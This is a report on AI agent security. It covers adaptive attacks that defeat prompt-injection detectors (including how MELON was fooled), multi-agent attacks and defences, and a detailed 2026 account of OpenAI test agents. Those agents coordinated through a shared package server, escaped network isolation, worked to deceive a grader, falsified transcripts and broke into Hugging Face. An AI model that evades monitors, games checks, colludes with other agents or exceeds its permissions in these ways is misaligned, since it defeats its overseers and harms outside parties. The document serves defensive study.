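| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. Letting either the classifier or the testers block a command would have reduced the misses to 110, or 10.4%. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 9.5%. The testers refused 13.6% of commands overall but only about 5% of those the classifier missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful. The counts are small, but they show that a weak second layer can add little even when its mistakes are close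 to independent.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Miss rates measured on a fixed set of attacks don't account for an attacker who knows the defences and looks for attacks that pass all of them. These adaptive attacks may be rare in a test set, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences this way, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. The attackers repeatedly wrote candidate prompts, tested them against the defence, and used the results to write better ones. Some experiments used a program to search for prompts, and others used people, including more than 500 participants in an online contest. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded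 90% against most of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate small model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 95% |

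Standard attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded against the first two only about 1% and 2% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the other three detectors.

Attackers can get past MELON, which checks for injections by running the model a second time. After a normal run, it gives the model the same tool results but asks only for a summary. If the model makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as coming from the tool results rather than the user and reports an injection. The successful attack told the model to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to summarise the file. The model then made the harmful call only in the first run, so MELON did not report it. A search program found attacks that worked 76% of the time, even without information about MELON.

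Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also got past several detectors at once, but most of their experiments tested one defence at a time, with a large computing budget and sometimes with access to a detector's confidence scores. All twelve defences depend on how a model responds to text, so the results provide little evidence about network rules or label checks, which wording cannot override.

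Anthropic's own figures depend just as much on the attacker. Its May 2026 account reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts. Anthropic calls these attempts adaptive, but the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, says the attacks in this benchmark came from a collection aimed at earlier models, and Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy.

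The same system card includes results from a stronger attacker, a program trained on the test scenarios. In coding tasks, it succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 2.34% of single attempts, and in 60% of scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each. The tasks differ from those in the easier benchmark, so not all of the increase is due to the attacker.

The card also compares Opus 4.8 with and without extra safeguards such as probes. These are the results when the model reasons before acting:

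| Task | Attempts that succeed: without → with safeguards | Scenarios with any success: without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts each | 7.03% → 2.09% | 57.5% → 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen, 200 attempts each | 7.14% → 5.11% | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Browsing, 10 attempts each | 31.5% → 0.5% | 62.8% → 3.9% |

The safeguards made a large difference in browsing and a moderate one in coding. In the screen tasks, they stopped some attempts but did not reduce the number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeded. That number rose by one, out of only 14 scenarios, which is not statistically significant. The browsing result is less certain than it looks, because professional testers developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7 and may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

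Newer models resist these attacks better. In the coding tests, the trained attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes and 0.18% with them. It still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 4 with them.

In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injections succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. The test could not show how much protection auto mode added, because the average success rate against those models without it was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts. The attacks were also tuned to the older Opus 4.7.

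### Why several layers are still worth having

A defence that a determined expert can get past still stops less skilled attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that limited purpose. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually do not know exactly which system they face, and that every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice them. A layer that forces an attacker to try 100 times instead of once is therefore useful if someone monitors the failed attempts. CoSAI recommends sending an alert for every blocked connection or attempt to change the sandbox, and storing the alerts where the agent cannot edit them.

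Layers can also guard against different things, as Claude Code's file and network rules do. Without the network rule, a prompt-injected agent could send out any key it can read. If the file rule were missing instead, the agent could change the files that keep it in the sandbox and then open the network itself. Each rule closes a route that the other leaves open, so multiplying their miss rates would misdescribe what they do.

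Layers of different kinds are also less likely to fail for the same reason. Claude complied with the phishing prompt in 24 of 25 runs, but the prompt could not have changed how a proxy that blocks unknown servers behaves. In the approved-domain attack, the proxy was bound to allow the upload, so only the model could have stopped it. A defender gains more by combining a model's judgement with a fixed rule than by adding a second detector that reads the same text.

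Fixed boundaries also have weaknesses. Anthropic reports that standard components such as gVisor and the hypervisor held up in its products, but the custom proxy around them failed. However, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays one tester's report that, in 2026 tests, an ordinary virtual machine was not enough for models skilled at cyberattacks because it contained too much software they could exploit.

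## 2025 and 2026: failures that appear only when agents interact

Per-agent sandboxes and tool rules do not cover the messages agents send one another. In a typical team, an orchestrator divides the user's task among specialists, such as one that reads files and another that runs code. The specialists report back in ordinary language, and the orchestrator chooses the next step based on what they say.

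*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. It gives four reasons. Agents hold private information, so none of them sees the whole situation. Network effects can turn a small disturbance, such as one injected message, into a large one. A group of agents may behave like a new agent with its own aims. Shared memory and files help agents work together but also give attackers a way in. Monitoring may also miss coordination between agents, because they could hide signals in messages that look ordinary even to someone reading all of them.

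McCullough's examples with ordinary programs show that the basic problem is older than AI agents. Rules about single runs, such as never contacting an unapproved server, usually still hold when components are connected. The claim is best read as a warning that testing agents one at a time does not guarantee a secure team. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also deliberately look ahead to threats that agent systems make possible but that people have not yet widely observed, so their paper describes what could go wrong but does not show how often it does.

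### Four ways interaction can matter

Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works and make the claim more precise by distinguishing four kinds of effect, based on what happens when a researcher removes the connection between agents. The examples here use Alice's mail reader and her fetch agent.

| Kind of effect | Without the connection, the failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | stays much the same | A hidden line in an email makes the mail reader write a false summary |
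| Amplified by interaction | becomes less likely or less harmful | The mail reader copies the line into a memory that ten other agents use |
| Produced by composition | disappears | The mail reader cannot fetch pages and the fetch agent cannot open mail, but the line passes from one to the other |
| Defined only between agents | has no meaning | Two agents must independently approve each payment, but both rely on the same forged invoice |

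Independent approval requires a second agent, so a researcher studying it has to keep both agents and change how they are related, for example by giving them separate sources.

Connecting agents can also make a system safer. Yang and colleagues note that the same arrangement may raise or lower the risk, depending on the models, their roles and what the system has to protect.

### Fragments that are harmless alone

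In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested a two-part attack. One part is a key, a piece of text in the user's request. The other is a template that an attacker has added to the hidden prompt of one specialist agent, perhaps one supplied by another company. The unwanted behaviour is meant to start only when the part of the request containing the key reaches that agent.

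In the experiment, one agent split each request into parts, such as finding a flight, checking an account and suggesting a hotel. A simulated router then sent each part to an agent. Arif and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each configuration and counted a success when the tampered agent's output contained a special marker word. They tested every combination of the two halves. These are the results for GPT-5-mini when the router was most likely to send the key to the tampered agent:

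| What was present | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither half | 0% |
| Key only | 5% |
| Template only | 3% |
| Both | 73% |

Yang and colleagues single out this design because it tests each half separately, which most attack papers don't do. The results were less clear with smaller models. In some configurations of Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, the template alone produced the marker in 40% to 50% of episodes, although Arif and colleagues describe such false activations as near zero.

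They model the success rate as a product:

P(success) = P(key reaches the tampered agent) × P(template works when it does)

The first factor depends on the router, which was a formula with an adjustable setting for how strongly the key attracts a request to the tampered agent. Reducing that setting to zero lowered the success rate for GPT-5-mini from 73% to 22%. Much of the headline figure therefore depends on an assumption about routers, and Arif and colleagues do not claim that this assumption describes any particular product.

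The second factor concerns a single agent and the text it receives. A tester who sent the right key to the tampered agent could trigger the behaviour without the rest of the team. In practice the tester would not know the key, so the agent would pass an ordinary inspection. The team brings the key and the template together.

Arif and colleagues also tested two common controls. Limiting agents to an approved list of tools reduced the success rate from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only its own part of the request reduced it to 58%. The second control applies least privilege, but the tampered agent still received the key, which was in the part it needed for its job. The tool-list result is weak evidence about real damage, because the experiment measured success by a word in the output, which a tool list does not block. The list would stop a real attack that needed an unapproved tool.

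Labels might not help either, because the key comes from the user and the template from an agent the developer chose to install. If the system trusts both sources, the join of their labels is still "trusted". Encryption would deliver the key unaltered. Filters that look for malicious text did much worse once the attacker had optimised where to put the two halves, because each filter examined one message or output at a time and the harmful meaning depended on combining the halves.

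### Permitted answers that reveal a secret together

A team of agents can leak private information even when no agent is faulty. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided data among agents so that none held the secret. In one of their examples, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has a record of what each customer bought, and the third has insurance claims. Someone who asks all three can learn that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. They can then infer that he is checking himself for heart trouble, which no agent has on record.

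Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios that required the same kind of combining of information, some leading to a sensitive conclusion and others to a harmless one. They used the model Qwen3-32B as the attacker and gave it a correct plan of what to ask, so the results approximate an upper limit on the leak and do not measure how often an attacker would work out the plan.

They varied the defending agents' model and how those agents decided whether to answer. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed completely, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the full answer.

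| How the agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Each agent estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent votes several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Several agents share their histories and vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

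The shared-history defence, CoDef, lets agents compare the questions they have received and the answers they have given, but not their private tables. Any agent can block an answer. CoDef protected most of the secrets and answered more harmless questions than the other two strong defences, but the questioner failed to get a full answer in about three in ten harmless scenarios.

Agents could block attacks without sharing their histories. With Qwen and Gemini, a single agent that voted several times blocked more attacks than CoDef. With GPT-5, telling each agent which combinations were sensitive and reminding it of earlier questions blocked 92.1% of attacks without the agents consulting each other. Part of the improvement may come from agents becoming more cautious in general. The experiment also compares defences rather than ways of dividing the data, so it does not show whether one agent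 holding every table would have leaked more or less.

Access checks allow this attack because the attacker is permitted to ask each agent each question. Encryption works as intended but does not stop it, since every answer goes to a permitted reader. Even perfect labels can allow it, because Denning's join lets anyone who may read all three sources read the combined data. The join adds no restriction when the combination reveals more than the separate sources. This is the aggregation problem that Goguen and Meseguer left outside noninterference. The attacker can also combine the answers in private notes, where no label or sandbox applies.

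To prevent the leak, a system needs a rule about the combination and a record of what each questioner has already learned from every agent, neither of which is part of any one agent's permissions.

### Honest agents that pass on a stranger's instructions

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied teams in which the attacker controlled none of the agents, only a file or web page that one of them read. They tested three open-source toolkits for building such teams: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In general terms, the attack works like this:

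1. The user asks the team to look at the page. The attacker has written it to resemble a report about the progress of the task.
2. The agent that reads the page passes its contents to the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator takes them as a genuine report and asks the agent that runs code to carry out the suggested next step.
4. That agent runs the attacker's program because the request came from the orchestrator.

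Triedman and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy problem, like the one with Hardy's compiler. The attacker's request reaches the code-running agent as though a trusted agent had written it.

They ran each combination of model, team layout, attack wording and user request ten times. The ranges below cover five team layouts, and the result for each layout is an average over its models. The individual results imply somewhat higher averages than these for the main attack in four of the five layouts.

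| What the team received | How often it ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|
| A web page resembling a progress report | 45–64% |
| An ordinary prompt injection | 0–1% |
| A direct request from the user to run harmful code | 0–50% |

Most of the successes with direct requests came from Google's Gemini 1.5 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o never ran harmful code when the user asked for it directly, and openly refused 72% of the time. But teams using GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the web-page attacks. All the models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe current products.

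Refusals and warnings sometimes got lost between agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the file-reading agent wrote one with a comment not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

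The attack violated no tool permissions, because the code-running agent was supposed to run code and the orchestrator was supposed to ask it to. The request would also have passed a check on its sender, since it did come from the orchestrator. Running the program in a container could protect the user's computer, but not the data inside the container. When Triedman and colleagues tested data theft on CrewAI with GPT-4o in every role, it succeeded in 27% of attacks from web pages and 37% of attacks from local files.

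The missing information was where the instruction came from and what the user had wanted. Labels and a trusted-action policy like those in FIDES would have stopped the attack if the page's label had carried over to both the reader's report and the orchestrator's new request.

Triedman and colleagues varied the attack or the request but always used a team of agents. They found that text resembling a progress report is far more effective than ordinary injections. Because their comparisons did not include one agent with both the browser and the code tool, we don't know how much using a team contributed to the attacks' success.

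### Carrying labels and authority across handoffs

Systems usually check who sent a message separately from tracking what happens to its contents. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes connecting the two. After the network has verified a message's source and confirmed that nobody altered the message, it attaches this information to the content as a label. The receiving agent keeps the label on the content in its memory and on anything it derives from the message, and checks the label before any protected action.

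A verified source could also justify looser rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation for a service might receive a less restrictive label, as long as a policy authorizes the exception and the system keeps enforcing it.

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, built and tested a system that carries labels through a whole team:

1. A language model reads the user's request and assigns labels from a fixed list of seven. Some mark sensitive data or passwords, and others mark risky actions such as sending data out or running code.
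2. Ordinary code copies the labels whenever one agent delegates work to another, sends it a message or rewrites a text.
3. Reversible actions can go ahead, but irreversible ones have to wait.
4. Once the whole plan is laid out, fixed rules search it for forbidden routes, such as one from a password to an outside server. A waiting action goes ahead only if the task needs it and its target has authorization.

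On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the team's completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. It added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. Waiting until the end works better for a task that finishes with one email than for one in which the agents must send a message and act on the reply.

Carrying labels between agents helps but does not stop every attack. In one test, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8% when only three of the seven labels could pass from one agent to another. Three kinds of attack designed to hide the evidence that SafeFlow relies on succeeded 21% to 25% of the time.

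Dai and colleagues also separated attacks that a single agent could recognise from those that became clear only across several agents. Without a defence, the first kind succeeded in 60% to 72% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the second in 65% to 77%, a difference of about five percentage points on each benchmark. The two groups contain different tasks, so the difference does not cleanly measure the effect of splitting an attack, but most attacks succeeded even when a single agent could recognise them.

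SafeFlow applies fixed rules to less dependable inputs. It relies on a language model to recognise sensitive information and reconstruct what each agent was doing, and on trusted software to record every message and tool call. If the record lacks one handoff, SafeFlow treats the two events that the handoff connected as unrelated.

A label records where information came from, but a delegated task also needs a record of who authorized it and for what purpose. Yang and colleagues describe several designs for this. Agentic JWT ties an authorization to the user's intent and to the workflow in which the agent may use it. SentinelAgent checks that intent along a chain of delegations. In Triedman and colleagues' attack, such a check could trace the request to run code back to a user who had only asked to see a page. Maris instead places reference monitors on the messages and tool calls between agents.

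All of these designs need genuine identities and must preserve the original purpose when one agent rephrases a task for another. They must also cover every relevant handoff. For example, Maris cannot enforce its policy on a message that bypasses its monitors. Cancelling an agent's authority does not remove what it has already copied into another agent's memory. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery from this kind of spread less directly than prevention.

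### What the evaluations have not isolated

Yang and colleagues also audited 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of agent teams. Most of them did not include the comparison needed to tell how much the interaction mattered. Some works appear in both of the first two rows:

| Question | Works to which it applied | Works that tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Would a single agent fail in the same way, or less badly? | 21 | 6 |
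| Does changing the relation between agents change the result? | 36 | 12 |
| What happens when agents join during a run? | 44 | 2, both with limits |

The other 15 works in the first row attacked a team or compared different teams. They found real failures, but some could be inherited from the individual agents. In the second row, a suitable test would remove a link between two agents or change what passes along it. The contribution of interaction is often unmeasured because such tests are missing, but their absence does not show that interaction is harmless.

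The results are also hard to compare. Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different things. If a team of agents exchanges ten messages in each run and the attacker corrupts one of them every time, the success rate is 10% per message and 100% per run. Readers can't tell from either figure whether the attack stopped at the first agent or reached a tool that could do damage.

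Twenty works examined a complete record of each run, but only one reported a graph of which events depended on which. A record can show that one agent received a hostile message before another used a tool, but not that the message caused the tool use. Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with the suspected link changed or removed.

In 42 of the 44 works, the team's members were fixed from the start. In the other two, agents could create new agents during a run, but a single administrator remained in charge. These evaluations reveal little about how strangers' agents gain one another's trust or later lose access, and they do not cover agents that nobody meant to connect, as in the OpenAI incident of 2026.

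## May to August 2026: isolated OpenAI agents connected through a shared package server

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions through a server they could all reach. They used it first to leave one another messages and later to get online.

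### The environment as designed

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with tools such as a command line and a way to install software packages. It controlled the network separately from the container, according to its technical report of August 26. Some agents could browse the web through a controlled cache, while others were meant to have no internet access.

Many tasks still required software packages. OpenAI did not want containers to contact the public sites that distribute them, so it ran its own copy of JFrog's package server, Artifactory, which could download packages from the internet and store them for the agents. Many containers logged in with the same credential. Artifactory also does not keep different users' activity separate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

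Each agent had a private container, but all of them could read from and write to the shared package server. In Lampson's access matrix, the server would be a column with read and write rights in every agent's row, so any agent could pass data to any other.

In ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden value, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the safeguards it applies to released products.

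### Notes on the server, May to early July

The first known message came from a training run. On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents exploring the server found such notes and began to add their own. They used the shared credential and did not exploit any vulnerability.

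Two weeks later, on May 26, agents gained internet access by using a flaw in Artifactory to make the server contact other sites for them. They relied partly on information from the notes. An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access at about the same time.

On June 26, agents exploited another flaw to become administrators of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

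Heavy use by the agents crashed the server on July 4. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline, blocked the flaw and withdrew the shared credential from new runs. On July 6 they brought up a rebuilt server, and doing so erased the messages. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, reported from a security conference.

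### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI restarted its security evaluations on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server and used a different feature of the server to set up a new message board. This board did not depend on the shared credential. According to METR, an agent needed only the permissions for installing packages.

The agent that started the main board was stuck on a task that was impossible because the vulnerability it had to use could not reveal the flag. Many other agents were in the same position. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

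Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the software. They held off submitting them because they had read in the ExploitGym paper that the grader also checks how an agent got its flag. Hundreds of agents spent several days working on ways to deceive this check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

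That work led them to Hugging Face. In its first statement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in as an attempt to obtain test solutions. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked.

1. On July 9, agents took control of an app that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. Modal's separation between its customers held.
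2. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet, and posted them on the board.
3. On July 11, agents combined such credentials with unknown flaws in the software that processes datasets at Hugging Face. They first read secrets from its servers and then ran their own commands there.
4. By July 13, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had run code on 41 of its data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories.

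Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. When its staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters worked as intended on each request but could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff had to use a model they could run themselves.

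OpenAI made the connection on July 20. An alert the day before had led it to a separate break-in, in which agents gained administrator control of one of its own research clusters. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored.

### METR's counts

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in that period, of which METR found that:

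- about 1,200 used the main message board;
- they sent more than 70,000 messages and files;
- about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Only a small minority of the agents found the board. Of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

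The message count comes from a copy of the server's contents, which METR and OpenAI believe holds at least 95% of what agents sent one another through Artifactory. METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain, because its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read. METR warns that this model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have been deceptive.

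The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in at least 96 of them agents had made the record show a different command or result from the real one. All the cases METR found were small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those systems used other records. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof also applies to the records the monitor reads.

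### Which controls held

| Stage | Held | Failed | Did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging messages, from May 12 | Containers; the block on direct internet access | None, because the server permitted the writes | Separation between agents on the package server |
| Reaching the internet, from May 26 | The block on direct internet access | Artifactory's limits on what it would fetch for an agent | An effective second barrier between the server and the internet |
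| Taking over the server, from June 26 | The alert on June 27 | Artifactory's check on administrator rights; the response to the alert | A separate credential for each run |
| Entering Hugging Face, July 10 to 13 | Hugging Face's detection | Its isolation of dataset processing; the secrecy of users' credentials | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning by OpenAI in these runs |
| Taking over OpenAI's cluster, July 19 | The alert that led to the shutdown | The barrier between a container and its host machine | A login check on stored files, which included key material from an earlier attack |

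The first row is the clearest case of secure components forming an insecure system. No agent left its container, and no software malfunctioned. Testing any one container on its own would have found nothing wrong, because the channel existed only when two agents used the same server.

The later rows involve component failures, but on July 9 an agent got around a control that was working. The agent had gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through the package server, which those controls had to let it reach.

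### Four explanations

Some critics mainly blame poor engineering. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) faults OpenAI for rebuilding the server in July without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. The blogger Alderson had expected ordinary users to configure sandboxes badly, but was surprised to see agents escape at leading AI companies.

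Better maintenance would have prevented some of the damage, but probably not the intrusion at Hugging Face. Agents used the Linux flaw on July 19, after that intrusion was over. The Artifactory flaws that let them onto the internet in July were previously unknown, so no patch was available. The shared credential mattered in May and June, but withdrawing it did not stop the messages, and agents built the July board without it.

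The missed warnings are harder to excuse, because people at OpenAI saw signs of the problem in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is a favourable test, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

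Training helps explain why so many agents behaved this way. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the model increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended ways to complete tasks, which had sometimes earned it rewards. Serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, also became more common. After the incident, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These findings are OpenAI's own, since METR's investigation did not cover training.

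A hundredfold reduction is a large improvement for one agent, but it protects less when tens of thousands of agents run at once and can share what they find. A single agent started the main board, and a single agent found the 14 credentials.

To measure how much the connection between agents contributed, Yang and colleagues' test would run the same agents again without the message board. METR could not do this because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so the evidence is indirect.

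Some of the evidence points to individual agents. On May 8, four days before the first note, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get online by attacking the server. On July 9, two agents independently took over their virtual machines.

Other behaviour required a group of agents. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. A few agents read the board and refused to take part. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, though it says their difficulty is hard to judge.

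The evidence fits amplification best. The agents were already inclined to cheat and to probe their surroundings, and the shared server let them pass their discoveries to one another. Without the software flaws, however, they could have exchanged notes but not escaped.

### OpenAI's lesson and its changes

OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and response. Its old design lacked this independence. Artifactory both supplied packages to the agents and isolated the agents from the internet, so a flaw in that one program could give them internet access.

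The company announced or had already made these changes:

- Risky code runs in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls.
- High-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled cache for specific tasks.
- OpenAI removed Artifactory from the agents' research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services.
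- It monitors the reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- It is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

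OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Independent barriers make it less likely that one flaw opens every route. They do less to stop messages between agents, because if several network controls all permit traffic to a shared server, they will all let the messages through. To prevent that, designers have to decide where each agent can write and who can read what it writes. For example, they could make the package store read-only or give each run its own copy. OpenAI describes its new limits on internet access in much more detail than any separation between agents.

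Other supporting services can also break agents' isolation. In late September, Green reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

### Green's argument about personal agents

Green's larger concern is a computer worm that spreads from one AI agent to another. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green says the two ingredients are text that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the text on. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes and test runs, but instructions left in the package server changed what other agents did. Green argues that personal agents belonging to different people could affect one another in the same way through email, Slack, WhatsApp or shared documents.

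Personal agents are in one way easier to link than OpenAI's agents, which needed software flaws to get online. Alice's assistant already has internet access and permission to send messages. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues' test assistant forwarded a hostile email to its contacts, and Green cites newer evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on injections that copy themselves. As of September 30, Green knew of no such attack outside tests.

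The comparison is imperfect because most of OpenAI's agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, and the model's training had encouraged collaboration. METR suggests that this shared background may be why they understood one another's very short messages. Many also had impossible tasks and enough computing budget to keep trying for days. Alice's assistant and her bank's may run on different models, with different jobs and no reason to seek each other's help. A worm can spread without agents cooperating, but only if its text works on many different agents.

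It also has to spread faster than it dies out:

new agents taken over by each hijacked agent = agents it reaches × share of them that obey and pass the text on

If each hijacked agent reaches 20 others and 10% of them obey, it hijacks two more on average, and the worm grows. If only 4% obey, the average is 0.8 and the worm dies out. A defence that blocks most forwarded injections could therefore stop an outbreak, even if it could not protect Alice from an attacker who keeps trying. FIDES-style labels or approval of outgoing messages could lower the share of agents that obey, and limits on how many messages an agent sends could lower the number it reaches. Green's argument would be much weaker if tests on agents from different companies, with their normal safeguards on, showed an average well below one.

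## 1999 to 2026: how threat models of whole systems are built

Engineers need a model of the whole system to anticipate a problem like the one with OpenAI's shared package server. In a threat model, designers specify what the system has to protect and from whom, what an attacker controls, and which parts they trust.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reduces threat modeling to four questions in *Agentic AI* (2025): what a team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team has done enough. Methods differ mainly in how they help answer the second question.

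### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Analysts often start with a data-flow diagram. It shows external entities such as Alice and the stranger, processes such as her assistant, data stores such as her mailbox, and arrows for the data moving between them. Extra lines mark the trust boundaries.

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft proposed STRIDE in 1999 as a checklist to use with a design. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat:

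| Threat | Example with Alice's assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's email appears to come from her bank |
| Tampering | Someone alters an email in her mailbox |
| Repudiation | No record shows who ordered a payment |
| Information disclosure | A stranger learns her account number |
| Denial of service | A flood of email uses up the assistant's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gains the use of her fetch tool |

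The analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time. All six threats can apply to a process. The analyst mainly considers tampering, disclosure and denial of service for data stores and data flows, and spoofing and repudiation for external entities.

This procedure finds part of the danger to Alice. The arrow from the fetch tool to the internet crosses a trust boundary, so the analyst will consider disclosure there. The arrow from the inbox looks safer than it is because nobody forged the sender or altered the email, yet the email's text changes what the assistant does next. An analyst who knows about prompt injection can record this threat as elevation of privilege, but the checklist does not lead the analyst to look for it.

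*STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends STRIDE's six categories to AI systems, so that tampering includes contaminating a model's training data and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking. The analyst marks the boundaries where a model's behaviour is probabilistic, applies the categories at each one, builds attack trees and chooses defences by risk score.

New definitions do not correct the arrows in a diagram. A hijacked model can send anything in its context through any tool it holds, so to be safe, a diagram needs an arrow from everything the model reads to every tool it can call. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a STRIDE-based scan that flagged a database query but missed that the query's parameters had passed through a language model and across three trust boundaries. Leath and Huang were presenting their own competing scanner. The security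 company Bishop Fox blames the assumption that each part has a fixed role, rather than STRIDE itself.

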